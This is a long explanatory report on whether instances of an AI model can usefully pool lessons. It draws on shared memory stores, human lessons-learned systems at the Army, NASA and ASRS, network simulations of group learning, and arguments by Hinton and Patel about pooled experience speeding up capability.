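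Whether to keep one library or many depends largely on how much the deployments differ, which is *t*² in the partial-pooling formula. Lan and colleagues assume that clients share a problem, and all clients in a run use the same model. Yang and colleagues' clients use different models, so a procedure that suits one may confuse another. For example, the server recorded that Qwen did better with short numbered steps, while the other two models could use longer explanations. Both groups' results can therefore be right for the fleets they studied. Instances of one model in one harness are closer to Lan and colleagues' case, unless their customers' tools and rules differ greatly.

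The choice between a common library and separate ones also depends on how well each can be tested. Suppose ten clients each have 20 test tasks and succeed on about half. Together they can measure a common library's success rate with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If each has its own library, the standard error is 11 points, so a client could easily accept a harmful change. Lan and colleagues similarly write that personalising libraries means losing a test that the whole population can apply.

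A proposed next step is a common core with a local layer for each client. For example, the core might tell agents to read an error message before guessing at a new format, while a wholesaler's local layer lists each carrier's format and overrides the core where the two disagree. All clients could test the core together. But a change to the core could still break a local rule that relied on it, so each client would also have to test the core with its own layer.

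### Retiring old facts

Partial pooling treats an old trial like a new one, so 25 successes from before the summer would keep supporting the carrier's old date format. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested what happens when a memory keeps such entries. Each run had 160 tasks in four stages. In the third stage, the tool that had previously worked for some tasks stopped working and a different one became correct, without any announcement. A separate test reversed users' preferences instead. Success rates during the full reversal, averaged over 50 runs, were:

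| Memory | Simulated tools | Tools working on real files | User preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 29.8% | 83.7% |
| Append-only: keeps every entry in use | 21.0% | 20.3% | 13.8% |
| Last-write-wins: a new entry replaces the old one | 21.0% | 20.3% | – |
| TEPA | 95.0% | 95.0% | 87.2% |

Append-only memory was worse than no memory in all three tests, because the old entries kept leading the agent to the wrong choice. Last-write-wins, which replaces old entries with new ones, did no better in the tool tests because it stored only successes. An agent that followed an old entry kept failing, so it never produced the success that would have replaced that entry. In a separate question-answering benchmark, where the new facts were stated outright, last-write-wins scored 89.0%, the same as TEPA, and append-only memory scored 58.3%.

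TEPA gives each entry a key for its subject, such as a carrier's date format, and a value, such as "year first". It counts the outcomes that support the entry (*S*) and those that contradict it (*F*). It retires an entry if (*S* + 1)/(*S* + *F* + 2) falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes. This rule is slow for a well-established entry, since one with 20 successes would need 49 failures. A second rule retires an entry when its recent success rate falls below 34%, once there are at least three outcomes. Retired entries go to an archive, where people can inspect them and new evidence can restore them.

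At 95%, TEPA failed about 2 of the 40 tasks in the reversal stage. But retiring entries this quickly risks discarding good lessons when outcomes are noisy. If the recent rate covered three trials, two failures would be enough to retire an entry, and a lesson that works 80% of the time has a 10% chance of failing at least twice in three trials. Unlike a single agent, a fleet can compare failures across deployments. If many deployments start failing with the same carrier on the same morning, the carrier has probably changed something or has an outage. If only one does, its own setup is the likelier cause, and the shared lesson should stay.

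The size of TEPA's advantage depends on unusually clean conditions. In the tests in the table, simple programs made the choices instead of language models, and every outcome came with the correct key. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, success in the reversal stage fell from 95.0% to 77.7%, still far above the alternatives. Over the whole preference test, TEPA did no better than having no memory. On a benchmark with a very long history, TEPA got no answers right, while append-only memory scored 35%. But the finding that stale entries can be worse than none doesn't depend on TEPA, and it is a strong reason not to let a shared store simply accumulate entries.

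### Tencent's Team Memory

Tencent's Team Memory, which entered beta testing in August 2026, has several of the features these remedies need. It lets a team's agents share skills, records distilled from conversations, linked pages made from documents, and maps of dependencies within a codebase. According to Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, new items are private by default, and their owner can share them with the whole team, selected people or agents, or a single agent. Skills go through review before being shared. According to Tencent's announcement, carried in AAP's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days*, each item also has an owner, a version, a status and a usage history.

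These records identify every item's source, and the access settings can keep one user's preferences from other users' agents. The version and status fields could support rollback and retirement. But Kerner found no description in Tencent's documentation of how to correct or expire a fact that other agents have already used, or how to decide between two agents' contradictory memories. Developers raised the same question within hours of the launch. GitHub Copilot's agents at least partly address this by checking a stored fact against the current code before using it. Team Memory also indexes code, so Tencent could add a similar check for programming. For a carrier's date format or a customer's delivery rules, someone would still have to decide what counts as evidence that an entry is wrong and who may retire it.

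## What do lessons-learned systems in human organisations show?

Human organisations faced Tencent's open question long before AI companies did: who may decide that a shared lesson is wrong or out of date? The US Army, NASA and American civil aviation each have a long-standing system for passing one group's lessons to people who weren't there. The systems differ most in what happens after someone files a report. The Army has staff who turn reports into training and doctrine, NASA mostly left its managers to search a database, and aviation's analysts alert whoever can fix the problem.

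### The Army: from an observation to a change in training

The Center for Army Lessons Learned seeks out lessons as well as receiving reports. The U.S. Army regulation *Army Lessons Learned Program* (2022) sets out a yearly cycle. Commands propose topics by the end of December, the centre drafts a plan from them, and Army headquarters publishes the plan by August for the following fiscal year. The centre then sends teams to observe major exercises and operations. It also interviews leaders of deployed units before they go home, and the Army encourages units to file their own reviews within 90 days in a database that the armed services share.

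Suppose several battalions find that a new radio drains its batteries faster than they can get replacements. The centre's analysts would look for the cause and check whether other units had the same problem. They could publish a bulletin on saving power and help the Army's schools add the advice to their courses. A better battery would need money and a decision from above, so the problem would go to a forum with a working group, a council of colonels and a committee of generals. If the generals agreed on a change, the Army's operations staff would have the job of checking that it happened.

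Since 2018 the Army has not required commanders of brigades (a few thousand soldiers each) or smaller units to take part in this process, although headquarters can still order reports on particular exercises. This saves these units paperwork, but much of what they learn now reaches the centre only if somebody volunteers it or a visiting team happens to see it.

The centre's website lists more than 200 publications, on subjects from laundry to tunnel warfare in Gaza, far more than any officer could read. Its Quick-Fire tool puts new observations alongside existing doctrine, training tasks and readiness data to help turn observations into finished lessons faster. This is evidence of effort, but not of how often soldiers do anything differently as a result. Auditors have examined that question much more closely at NASA.

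### NASA: a database that few managers found useful

NASA's Lessons Learned Information System began on paper in 1992 and moved online two years later. An engineer or project team submits a lesson to a committee at their NASA centre, such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. The committee checks the lesson with an expert if necessary and adds a recommendation. The centre's data manager then gets clearance on export controls, patents, legal questions and publicity. A manager at headquarters reviews the result, and a curator uploads it.

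NASA's rules also require the centres to work lessons into their training and engineering documents, so that engineers can follow them without searching the database. But according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012), six of the ten centres did not cross-reference lessons to their engineering standards, and four had no lessons-learned committee.

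The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had examined the system a decade earlier, after NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999. *NASA* (2002) presents the results of GAO's survey of managers.

| | GAO, survey in 2001 | NASA Office of Inspector General, audit of 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 115 of 192 programme and project managers | 28 managers of missions launched from 2005 to May 2011 |
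| Use | 27% had not known that the system existed | 16 had used it |
| Contributions | 23% had submitted a lesson in the past two years, and 43% had not | 12 had contributed lessons |
| Usefulness | 53% found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time | 6 called the system useful |

The two surveys used different questions and covered different groups, so comparing them can't show whether use rose or fell. In both, many managers had neither contributed to the system nor got much out of it, even though NASA's rules in 2001 required them to contribute to it and use it.

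Managers gave GAO several reasons. The database held just over 900 lessons on so many subjects that relevant ones were hard to find, and one official said reviewing them took about two weeks. NASA never rechecked lessons after publishing them, so old entries stayed indefinitely. Managers had little time to write lessons, and some feared that admitting mistakes would damage their careers. In 2012, managers again complained of outdated entries, poor search and lack of time. One manager had found nothing useful but said "we were able to say that we had checked this box".

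NASA's engineers still learned from one another. In GAO's survey, managers said they got lessons mainly from engineering reviews, project briefings and conversations with colleagues. One manager told the inspector general that the team applied its lessons directly to the next satellite in the same series and saw no use for them elsewhere. Lessons spread well enough within a project or a centre, but much less well between centres, which is where the database was meant to help.

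An organisation can know a lesson and still not apply it because of other pressures. NASA learned from the failure of Mars Observer, launched in 1992, that it was important to receive data from a spacecraft during critical moments. Yet in 1999 it flew the Mars Polar Lander with no means of sending data during its descent, and the lander was lost. A review board concluded that the engines had probably shut down early because the legs produced a false landing signal as they opened. Data from the descent wouldn't have saved the lander, but it could have given engineers firmer evidence of the cause. GAO describes the omission as NASA's decision, and in its own reviews NASA blamed tight budgets and schedules for the Mars failures. Since NASA already knew the lesson, a better search engine would not necessarily have changed that decision.

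GAO's seven recommendations included appointing one manager for lessons learned, linking the separate databases that centres had built, rewarding people who shared lessons, expanding mentoring, improving search, and measuring whether the effort worked. NASA agreed and improved the search, but it never finalised the strategy it drafted in 2002. Until 2007 NASA required managers to submit lessons throughout a project, for example at major milestones. After that it required lessons only at the end, when the people who had made the early decisions might have left.

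A committee and a budget were evidently not enough to produce lessons either. From 2008 to 2010, JPL received $70,000 for the system and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed 5. Glenn's money also paid for some agency-wide work, so the cost per lesson isn't directly comparable. But Glenn and JPL were the only two centres that fully followed NASA's procedure, and over six years Glenn contributed 6 lessons and JPL 71.

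In 2012 NASA's inspector general recommended that the agency adopt a comprehensive knowledge-sharing strategy, write new rules to match it, and decide whether the database was worth keeping. The chief engineer agreed to appoint a chief knowledge officer, but defended the database's annual cost of about $750,000 by citing monthly usage figures. The inspector general remained sceptical. The usage figures counted visits, and GAO had noted ten years earlier that NASA counted searches but did not record whether anyone had applied a lesson.

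### Aviation: reporting without punishment

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

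The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the programme had received no reports after six months. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and the pilots' union objected to giving it the information. NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting reports in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

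The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two protections for people who report. First, NASA keeps their identities confidential by returning the part of the form that names them, keeping no copy, and removing other identifying details. Second, the FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone. Reports of crimes and accidents are exceptions, and NASA passes them on with names attached.

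The other protection is limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension on a person who meets four conditions:

1. The violation was not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
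4. The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

This gives a pilot who has made an honest mistake a strong personal reason to report it quickly. NASA's managers, by contrast, had little to gain from describing their mistakes in the lessons database.

Two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They group reports about the same event and may phone the reporter for details before removing the name. If they see a hazard, they send an alert to an organisation that can deal with it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes several results. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted cross so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for a taxiway. After another, the FAA arranged to correct charts that disagreed about the direction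 of a holding pattern. In Charlotte, an apparent fault in the airport's procedures turned out to be one controller's wrong instruction.

By April 2026, ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Its reports also contributed to wider changes, such as the 1981 rule against non-essential cockpit activity during critical parts of a flight. NASA admits that nobody can count the accidents such changes have prevented.

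ASRS does not verify the reports it passes on, according to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, because reporting is voluntary. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistics based on the reports. An airport with ten reports may have a worse hazard than one with two, or its pilots may just be more conscientious about reporting.

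### Warnings that nobody acted on

ASRS can't order anyone to fix a hazard. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Pilots had been reporting near misses there to ASRS for at least two decades, according to NBC Chicago. ABC News quoted a captain who had called the airport "probably the most dangerous airport in the United States".

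The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, but didn't analyse the data adequately or act in time. The FAA also failed to act on recommendations from local controllers. The Army took little part in safety reporting systems and had no programme to monitor flight data from helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff didn't notice that helicopters routinely flew above the permitted altitude. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) lists the lack of data sharing and analysis among the safety issues.

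The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, since ASRS alone receives thousands of reports a month about all kinds of hazards. But the controllers had identified specific places where aircraft came into conflict. In 1974 the warning never reached the people who needed it. Before the 2025 collision, the authority that designed the helicopter routes received the warning but didn't change the routes.

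### How much sites learn from one another

Audits can show whether people use a lessons-learned system, but not how much they gain from others' experience. Economists and management researchers have estimated that gain from production records. The cost of each unit usually falls as an organisation makes more of a product, and researchers can test whether one site's unit costs also fall when another site gains experience.

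In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995), Darr, Argote and Epple followed 36 pizza shops in southwestern Pennsylvania for a year and a half. All belonged to the same chain, but ten franchisees owned them. As a shop made more pizzas, its cost per pizza fell. It also fell when other shops with the same owner gained experience, but not when shops with different owners did. Managers who worked for the same owner knew one another personally, met and talked by phone. An owner's decisions might also have cut costs at several shops at once, which would look like learning in this kind of data.

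The shops also lost knowledge quickly. Darr and his co-authors modelled a shop's stock of knowledge *K* in week *t* as

*K*ₜ = λ*K*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ,

where *q*ₜ is that week's output and λ is the share of knowledge that survives from one week to the next. They estimated λ at about 0.83. After four weeks, 0.83⁴ or 47% of a given piece of experience would remain, and after a year practically none. At a steady rate of production, the stock would stop growing at 1/(1 − 0.83), or about six weeks' worth of output. Staff turnover, which is high in fast food, is one likely reason.

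Irwin and Klenow found more learning between competitors in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994). They used quarterly data from memory-chip makers on seven generations of chips from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by about 20% on average with each doubling of experience. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as it did when a rival made one more, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

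A firm learns a third as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own, but rivals can still supply most of its experience if they make enough chips. If a firm makes 10% of the world's chips, its own production counts for 10 units of experience and everyone else's for 90/3, or 30, so three-quarters of its effective experience comes from rivals. Only a firm with more than a quarter of world output would learn more from its own production than from everyone else's. But experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next. Irwin and Klenow had to infer costs from prices and market shares, so their three-to-one ratio depends on assumptions about how the firms competed.

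Chip makers may have learned more from rivals than the pizza shops did because they could buy the same equipment, hire one another's engineers and study one another's products. In both studies, organisations learned more from their own experience than from that of outsiders.

### Why good practices stay where they are

Szulanski's *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996) studied 122 attempts in eight companies to move a successful practice from one part of the company to another, using 271 questionnaires from people involved. It looked for obstacles in the practice itself, in the people who had it, in those who were supposed to adopt it, and in the relationship between the two groups.

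Szulanski found three main obstacles behind such failures: the recipients lacked the background to use the practice, nobody fully understood why it worked, or the two sides had a difficult relationship. These mattered more than the motivational problems managers often blame, such as one department hoarding its methods or another rejecting anything it didn't invent. The evidence comes from participants' own answers, and people may be slow to admit that they didn't want to cooperate. Still, the result helps explain why NASA's orders to use its database achieved so little, since an order can't make a lesson from one spacecraft apply to a very different one.

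### Which obstacles identical AI copies would lack

| Obstacle | In human organisations | Among instances of one AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff turnover | Pizza shops lost half their knowledge in about a month | Written lessons and weights outlast any session |
| Reluctance to share | NASA managers feared for their careers | Instances have no careers, but customers can refuse to share |
| Little time to read | Reviewing 900 lessons took two weeks | Reading takes minutes, at some cost in computing |
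| Lack of background | Recipients couldn't use the practice | Every instance has the same abilities, though tools differ |
| Unclear causes | A practice works and nobody knows why | Remains, though repeated trials can help |
| Missing scope | Lessons came from very different missions | Remains |
| Unverified reports | ASRS passes on reports without checking them | Remains |
| Too many entries | Managers couldn't find the relevant lessons | Remains, because search is imperfect |

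In one sense a fleet of AI instances has much more turnover than a pizza shop, because sessions end all the time. But each new instance is as capable as the last and can read everything the last one wrote down. Saved lessons can still become outdated, as NASA's did.

Instances also don't need immunity to report a mistake, since their software can record every step. Their owners would be the ones most reluctant to share. The wholesaler's rival is in much the same position as a pizza shop with a different owner. Removing that barrier could have a downside, because in some models of group learning, groups that share too quickly settle on a mediocre method.

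An AI model could read the lessons in much less time than a person. If each of NASA's 900 lessons ran to 500 words, the whole database would come to about 600,000 tokens, which fits in the larger context windows. But reading all of it before every task would be expensive, so a fleet would still depend on search. The fleet's store could also grow much faster than NASA's, which gained 265 lessons in six years.

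A fleet could improve most on human organisations where the obstacle is unclear causes. NASA couldn't land a second spacecraft to test one change, but a developer can run a hundred instances on the same task, half with a lesson and half without. That works when a task is cheap to repeat and has a clear result, as in much of programming. It doesn't work for real freight bookings, because the carrier would charge for each one, or for advice whose effects take months to appear.

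Candour and fast reading also would not give agents the authority to fix the problems they find. If thousands of agents noticed that a carrier's software was losing bookings, they could warn one another within minutes and avoid that carrier, but someone at the carrier would still have to repair the software.

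## Can sharing too quickly make a group learn less?

If thousands of agents stop using a carrier within minutes of a warning, they avoid a lot of trouble when the carrier is unreliable. But if its problems lasted only a morning, they may all abandon a good carrier and never discover the mistake. A group that shared the warning more slowly might have kept a few customers with the carrier long enough to see that it was still reliable.

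March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, described the underlying choice between exploitation, which means using and refining what already works, and exploration, which means trying alternatives that may turn out worse. For example, an agent exploits when it keeps booking the best carrier it knows and explores when it tries a new one. Exploitation produces good results sooner and more reliably, so organisations that learn from their results tend to do too much of it.

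### Why March's fast learners ended up with a worse code

March simulated an organisation with 50 members and a code, meaning its rules and accepted beliefs. The world consists of 30 facts, each either +1 or −1. Members start with random opinions about each fact, including no opinion, and the code starts with none. In each period, two things happen:

1. Wherever the code holds an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's opinion with probability *p*₁.
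2. The code moves towards the members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it about a fact, it switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*, where *k* is the number of these members who disagree minus the number who don't.

Eventually all the members agree with the code and learning stops, even if the code is wrong. A high *p*₁ makes this happen sooner but leaves the code with fewer correct opinions, because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. With *p*₁ at 0.9, a member who is right where the code is wrong has a 10% chance of still disagreeing after one period and a 1% chance after two. With *p*₁ at 0.1, the chance is still 35% after ten periods, so the code has much longer to pick up the better opinion.

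The best codes came from a high *p*₂ and a low *p*₁. For a shared store, that would mean accepting good lessons quickly while letting instances be slow to abandon their own methods. March also found that a mixture of fast and slow learners produced a better code than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast ones got most of the benefit, so no member has a reason to choose to learn slowly. A developer could make some instances learn slowly.

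### Ten learners and an unlucky start

The same thing can happen when every learner reasons correctly from the evidence. Suppose ten booking agents can request delivery slots in the usual way, which works half the time, or in a new way. The new way works 60% of the time, but the agents know only that the rate is either 60% or 40%. Five agents doubt that the new way is better, putting the chance at 25%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 45%. The other five favour it, putting the chance at 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%. Each agent makes five requests a day, using whichever method it thinks is better.

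By Bayes' rule, each success with the new method multiplies an agent's odds that the method is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. On the first day the five optimists make 25 attempts and succeed 11 times, when 15 would be average. Failures outnumber successes by three, so if all ten agents see these results at once, everyone's odds are divided by 1.5³, or about 3.4. The most confident agent's odds fall from 3 to 0.89, just below even, so all ten go back to the usual method. Using it gives them no information about the new one, so they never learn that the new one was better.

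Now suppose the agents keep their results to themselves for three days. On the first day the optimists, from least to most confident, have 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 successes. The first two give up, but the other three still favour the new method and continue. Over the next two days each has six successes in ten tries, which is average. When the agents pool their results, they have 29 successes and 26 failures. This multiplies everyone's odds that the new method is better by 3.4, which is enough to persuade the most doubtful agent, so all ten adopt the better method.

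With immediate sharing, there is a 73% chance that the first day's results convince all ten agents to use the better method, and only an 8% chance that they make all ten give up on it. Waiting to share results therefore usually means two extra days in which some agents use the worse method.

### Simulated networks

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives a smaller example of this kind, with four medical researchers and a new treatment, and then simulates it in groups of up to about ten, comparing three networks. In a cycle, each researcher sees only two neighbours' results. A wheel is a cycle in which one member is also connected to everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. In 10,000 runs for each group size, the cycle settled on the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network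 was much faster.

Zollman then tested every possible network of six researchers. Each succeeded in between 80% and 90% of runs, and the slowest took at least three times as long as the fastest. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. In sparse networks, a string of unlucky results reached only a few researchers, so others kept testing.

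In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, also from 2007, each solution to a problem is a string of yes-or-no choices, and the value of one choice can depend on several others. Agents improve their solutions step by step and also copy better ones from their neighbours. Step-by-step improvement leads to the best solution if the choices are independent, but if they interact, an agent can get stuck at a solution that any single change would make worse, even though a very different solution is better. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports that in this simulation, agents who saw only nearby agents did better in the long run than agents who saw everybody. With full sharing, all the agents soon copied the best early solution and got stuck on it.

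### How hard the problem has to be

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran Zollman's model with other settings and found that the advantage of sparse networks usually disappeared. Zollman had compared methods that succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time. With ten agents making 1,000 attempts per round, the cycle's advantage was below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and zero at 52.5%.

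By a rough calculation, it takes about a million trials for a difference of 0.1 points to equal two standard errors, but only 1,600 for a difference of 2.5 points. Ten agents can collect 1,600 results in a single round, so bad luck is unlikely to mislead them when the difference is that large.

Larger groups also gained less from sparse networks. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%. But the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network. Few developers would wait about 100 times as long to avoid an error rate below 1%.

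This is mostly reassuring for a large fleet. A carrier's date format either works or doesn't, and thousands of instances can test it. The risk is greater for methods that few instances have tried and whose results are noisy, such as a new way to negotiate prices or plan a research project. Rosenstock and colleagues' results also apply only to a choice between two methods, so they don't rule out the problem Lazer and Friedman describe, in which agents get stuck because they never look at a distant solution.

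### Groups of people

Experiments with people have given conflicting results. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched for the best solution to a complex problem. Groups whose networks spread information quickly did better, even though the problem had features that should have favoured slow networks. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, held data science competitions, and the slower networks won every trial.

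A review by Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023), *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, suggests that groups need to keep a variety of solutions for a while, and that slow communication is only one way to do so. People in Mason and Watts's fully connected groups kept trying different things even though they could see one another's answers. In a later study of a similar task, players used one another's answers to avoid searching where others had already looked. Simulated agents that always copy the best neighbour don't do this.

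The review also describes a game in which players combine ingredients into potions and can use successful potions to make better ones. Over half of the partly connected groups escaped the path set by their early discoveries, but none of the fully connected groups did. Separate groups could develop different potions and combine them later.

The best network also depends on how members use what they see. *What Makes Groups Successful?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that in Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations, dense networks did better when members adopted the most common solution, and sparser networks did better when members copied the most successful person. An agent that loads the highest-rated skill in a store is using the second strategy.

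Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, distinguish copying a colleague's solution from asking what the colleague would do next in the asker's position. They simulated groups of 16 agents with 100 possible skills, where each skill let an agent see different next steps. On complex problems, the best solution found by groups that only copied was worse than the best found by agents working alone, although copying raised the average member's result. A line of agents did better than a fully connected group when agents only copied, but the fully connected group did better when they mostly asked for suggestions. Fully connected groups that asked for suggestions first and copied later had both the best top solution and the best average result.

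### Why copies of one model start out alike

Asking colleagues helps in that simulation because the agents have different skills. If all 16 had the same skill, a colleague could suggest nothing an agent couldn't already see for itself. People on a team may have studied different subjects and made different mistakes in earlier jobs. Instances of one model are much closer to the same-skill case, because they begin with the same weights and, given the same context, have the same probabilities of producing each answer. In the ten-agent example, they would all start with the same confidence in the new method, and if that were 45%, none of them would ever test it.

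Instances still differ for two reasons. The first is that a model picks its words partly at random. If it has a 1% chance of trying an unusual method, about 10 of 1,000 instances will try it. If the chance is one in a million, there is only about a 0.1% chance that any of the 1,000 will, so a large fleet can make up for a low probability but not a negligible one. The second is context, because users bring different problems, files and opinions, and a user's correction can introduce an idea the model would almost never have produced on its own.

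Sharing reduces these differences. When all instances load the same lesson, their contexts become more alike, and training on it shifts every instance's probabilities in the same direction. In March's model, replacing some members improved the code when members learned quickly from it, because the newcomers had different opinions, even though they knew less on average. Turnover also kept the code useful when facts changed at random. Without it, the code's accuracy eventually fell to that of guessing. March's results suggest that a fleet's constant turnover brings little of these benefits. An instance that loads the store before doing anything else resembles a recruit who already agrees with the code, and March notes that such recruits contribute much less exploration.

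Experiments with language models suggest the same, though few researchers have tested how networks affect what these agents learn. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (July 2026) reported finding no earlier study that had placed groups of them on different networks for a search task like those used with people. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), teams of agents proposed scientific projects. Adding agents didn't guarantee more varied ideas, and dense communication led to early agreement. The study also attributes part of the loss of variety to the models' alignment. Teams produced more varied proposals when agents wrote down ideas before seeing one another's, or worked in isolated subgroups. However, the judged quality of the ideas differed only modestly, so the study is good evidence that separation preserves variety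 but weak evidence that it improves results.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had to learn which peers were worth consulting. When the agents had different contexts, those that relied on prompting alone often settled on a single peer and did worse than agents that chose peers at random. Training them to explore helped, even with GPT-5.

### Delay sharing, or keep some instances exploring?

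The strongest support for delayed sharing comes from simulations, mainly of hard problems and agents that copy one another. Experiments with people have had mixed results. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* cites a finding that intermittent communication can work better than constant contact because it restores independent exploration. A developer could publish error messages and file formats at once but hold back judgments about which strategy is best until several groups of instances have tested them separately. SkillClaw's nightly updates already create a short delay, although every agent then receives the same revision.

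Rosenstock and colleagues argue that it is better to share all the data and prevent people from giving up too early. One way is to require a minimum amount of evidence. If the ten agents had to collect 100 results with the new method before anyone could drop it, the chance that all of them would wrongly drop it would fall from 8% to about 1%. This rule is low-risk when the method is harmless, but bad when the method might lose a customer's freight.

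Another way is to have some instances keep testing methods that currently look worse. In the example with immediate sharing, one agent could be required to continue with the new method after the bad first day. If it then had an average day, with three successes in five, the pooled record would improve enough for the two most confident agents to return to the method. Rosenstock and colleagues also discuss simulations in which agents try the apparently worse option at random. When eight agents explored 5% of the time, they did better in a cycle than in a complete network, but at 35% they did better in the complete network, where everyone shares with everyone. The difference between networks again shrank as the problem became easier.

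A large fleet can test a new method with few extra failures overall. Suppose 1,000 instances each handle five requests a day, and the developer uses 50 instances to test the method. If it works 40% of the time instead of the usual 50%, the fleet has about 25 more failures a day out of 5,000 requests. If it works 60% of the time, switching the whole fleet to it adds about 500 successes a day. The 250 daily tests are enough to distinguish these cases fairly reliably. But the customers affected by the 25 extra failures may not have agreed to take part. Where tasks are easy to repeat, the developer can run the tests on its own machines instead.

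The peer-selection experiment suggests that software should choose the explorers at random, because agents that were prompted to explore did so badly. Some explorers could also start without the shared store, or with an older checkpoint or a different model. This would restore some of the variety that March's recruits brought, and simulations support mixing different approaches. Nobody appears to have tested this in a deployed fleet.

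How much variety a group should keep also depends on the task. A wholesaler needs nearly every booking to succeed, so it benefits from agents that copy a reliable method. A mathematician with 1,000 instances working on one proof needs only one of them to succeed, so it helps if they try different methods, even if the other 999 fail.

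## Would pooled experience sharply speed up AI capability?

The measured gains from sharing are modest so far, usually a few percentage points from shared stores and small changes in how many of Composer's edits remain in place. Some prominent people in AI expect far larger gains. They argue that once instances can learn on the job as well as people do, a developer could combine what the instances learn into a model more capable than any person.

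### Hinton, Patel and Sutskever

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that no two brains are wired alike, so a teacher can't copy connections into a student's head and has to rely on slow imitation. Copies of a digital model have identical weights, so they can exchange what they learn directly. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," he said at a 2023 conference, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. The article compares such a model to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and notices trends that a doctor with a thousand patients would miss.

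Hinton's statement is true of copies that average their changes during training, but not of ordinary deployed instances, whose weights stay frozen. His example of a model that knows far more than any person is GPT-4, which got that knowledge from training before its release. GPT-4 is good evidence that many machines can learn together from existing text, but it provides little evidence about learning from work.

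Dwarkesh Patel, a writer and podcaster, suggested in a 2025 thread that humanlike continual learning could lead to a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even "if there's no more algorithmic progress" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*). An intelligence explosion usually means that AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. In Patel's version, copies of one model take jobs across the economy, each learns its own job, and the developer combines the results. His essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with one way to do this. Specialised agents would bring what they learned on the job back to a central model, which would absorb it in batches through distillation, meaning training one model to reproduce another's behaviour.

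In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, described superintelligence as an exceptionally good learner, like "a superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little at first and goes on to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that if instances learned every job at the same time and pooled what they knew, the combined model would in effect be superintelligent without improving its own software. Sutskever was more cautious, saying that very rapid economic growth was possible but hard to predict, and he expected a learner as good as a person to be 5 to 20 years away.

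Patel's merged model would surpass people first in breadth. If it matched an average accountant, an average radiologist and an average lawyer, no person could equal its range, but it would still make an average lawyer's mistakes. To surpass the best lawyers, it would have to keep improving from experience well beyond what one career provides.

### What is in a trillion bits?

Hinton often describes the advantage in terms of bandwidth. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their changes. A sentence holds about 100 bits, according to a lecture summarised in Teamday's *Geoffrey Hinton*, so the digital exchange is about ten billion times larger.

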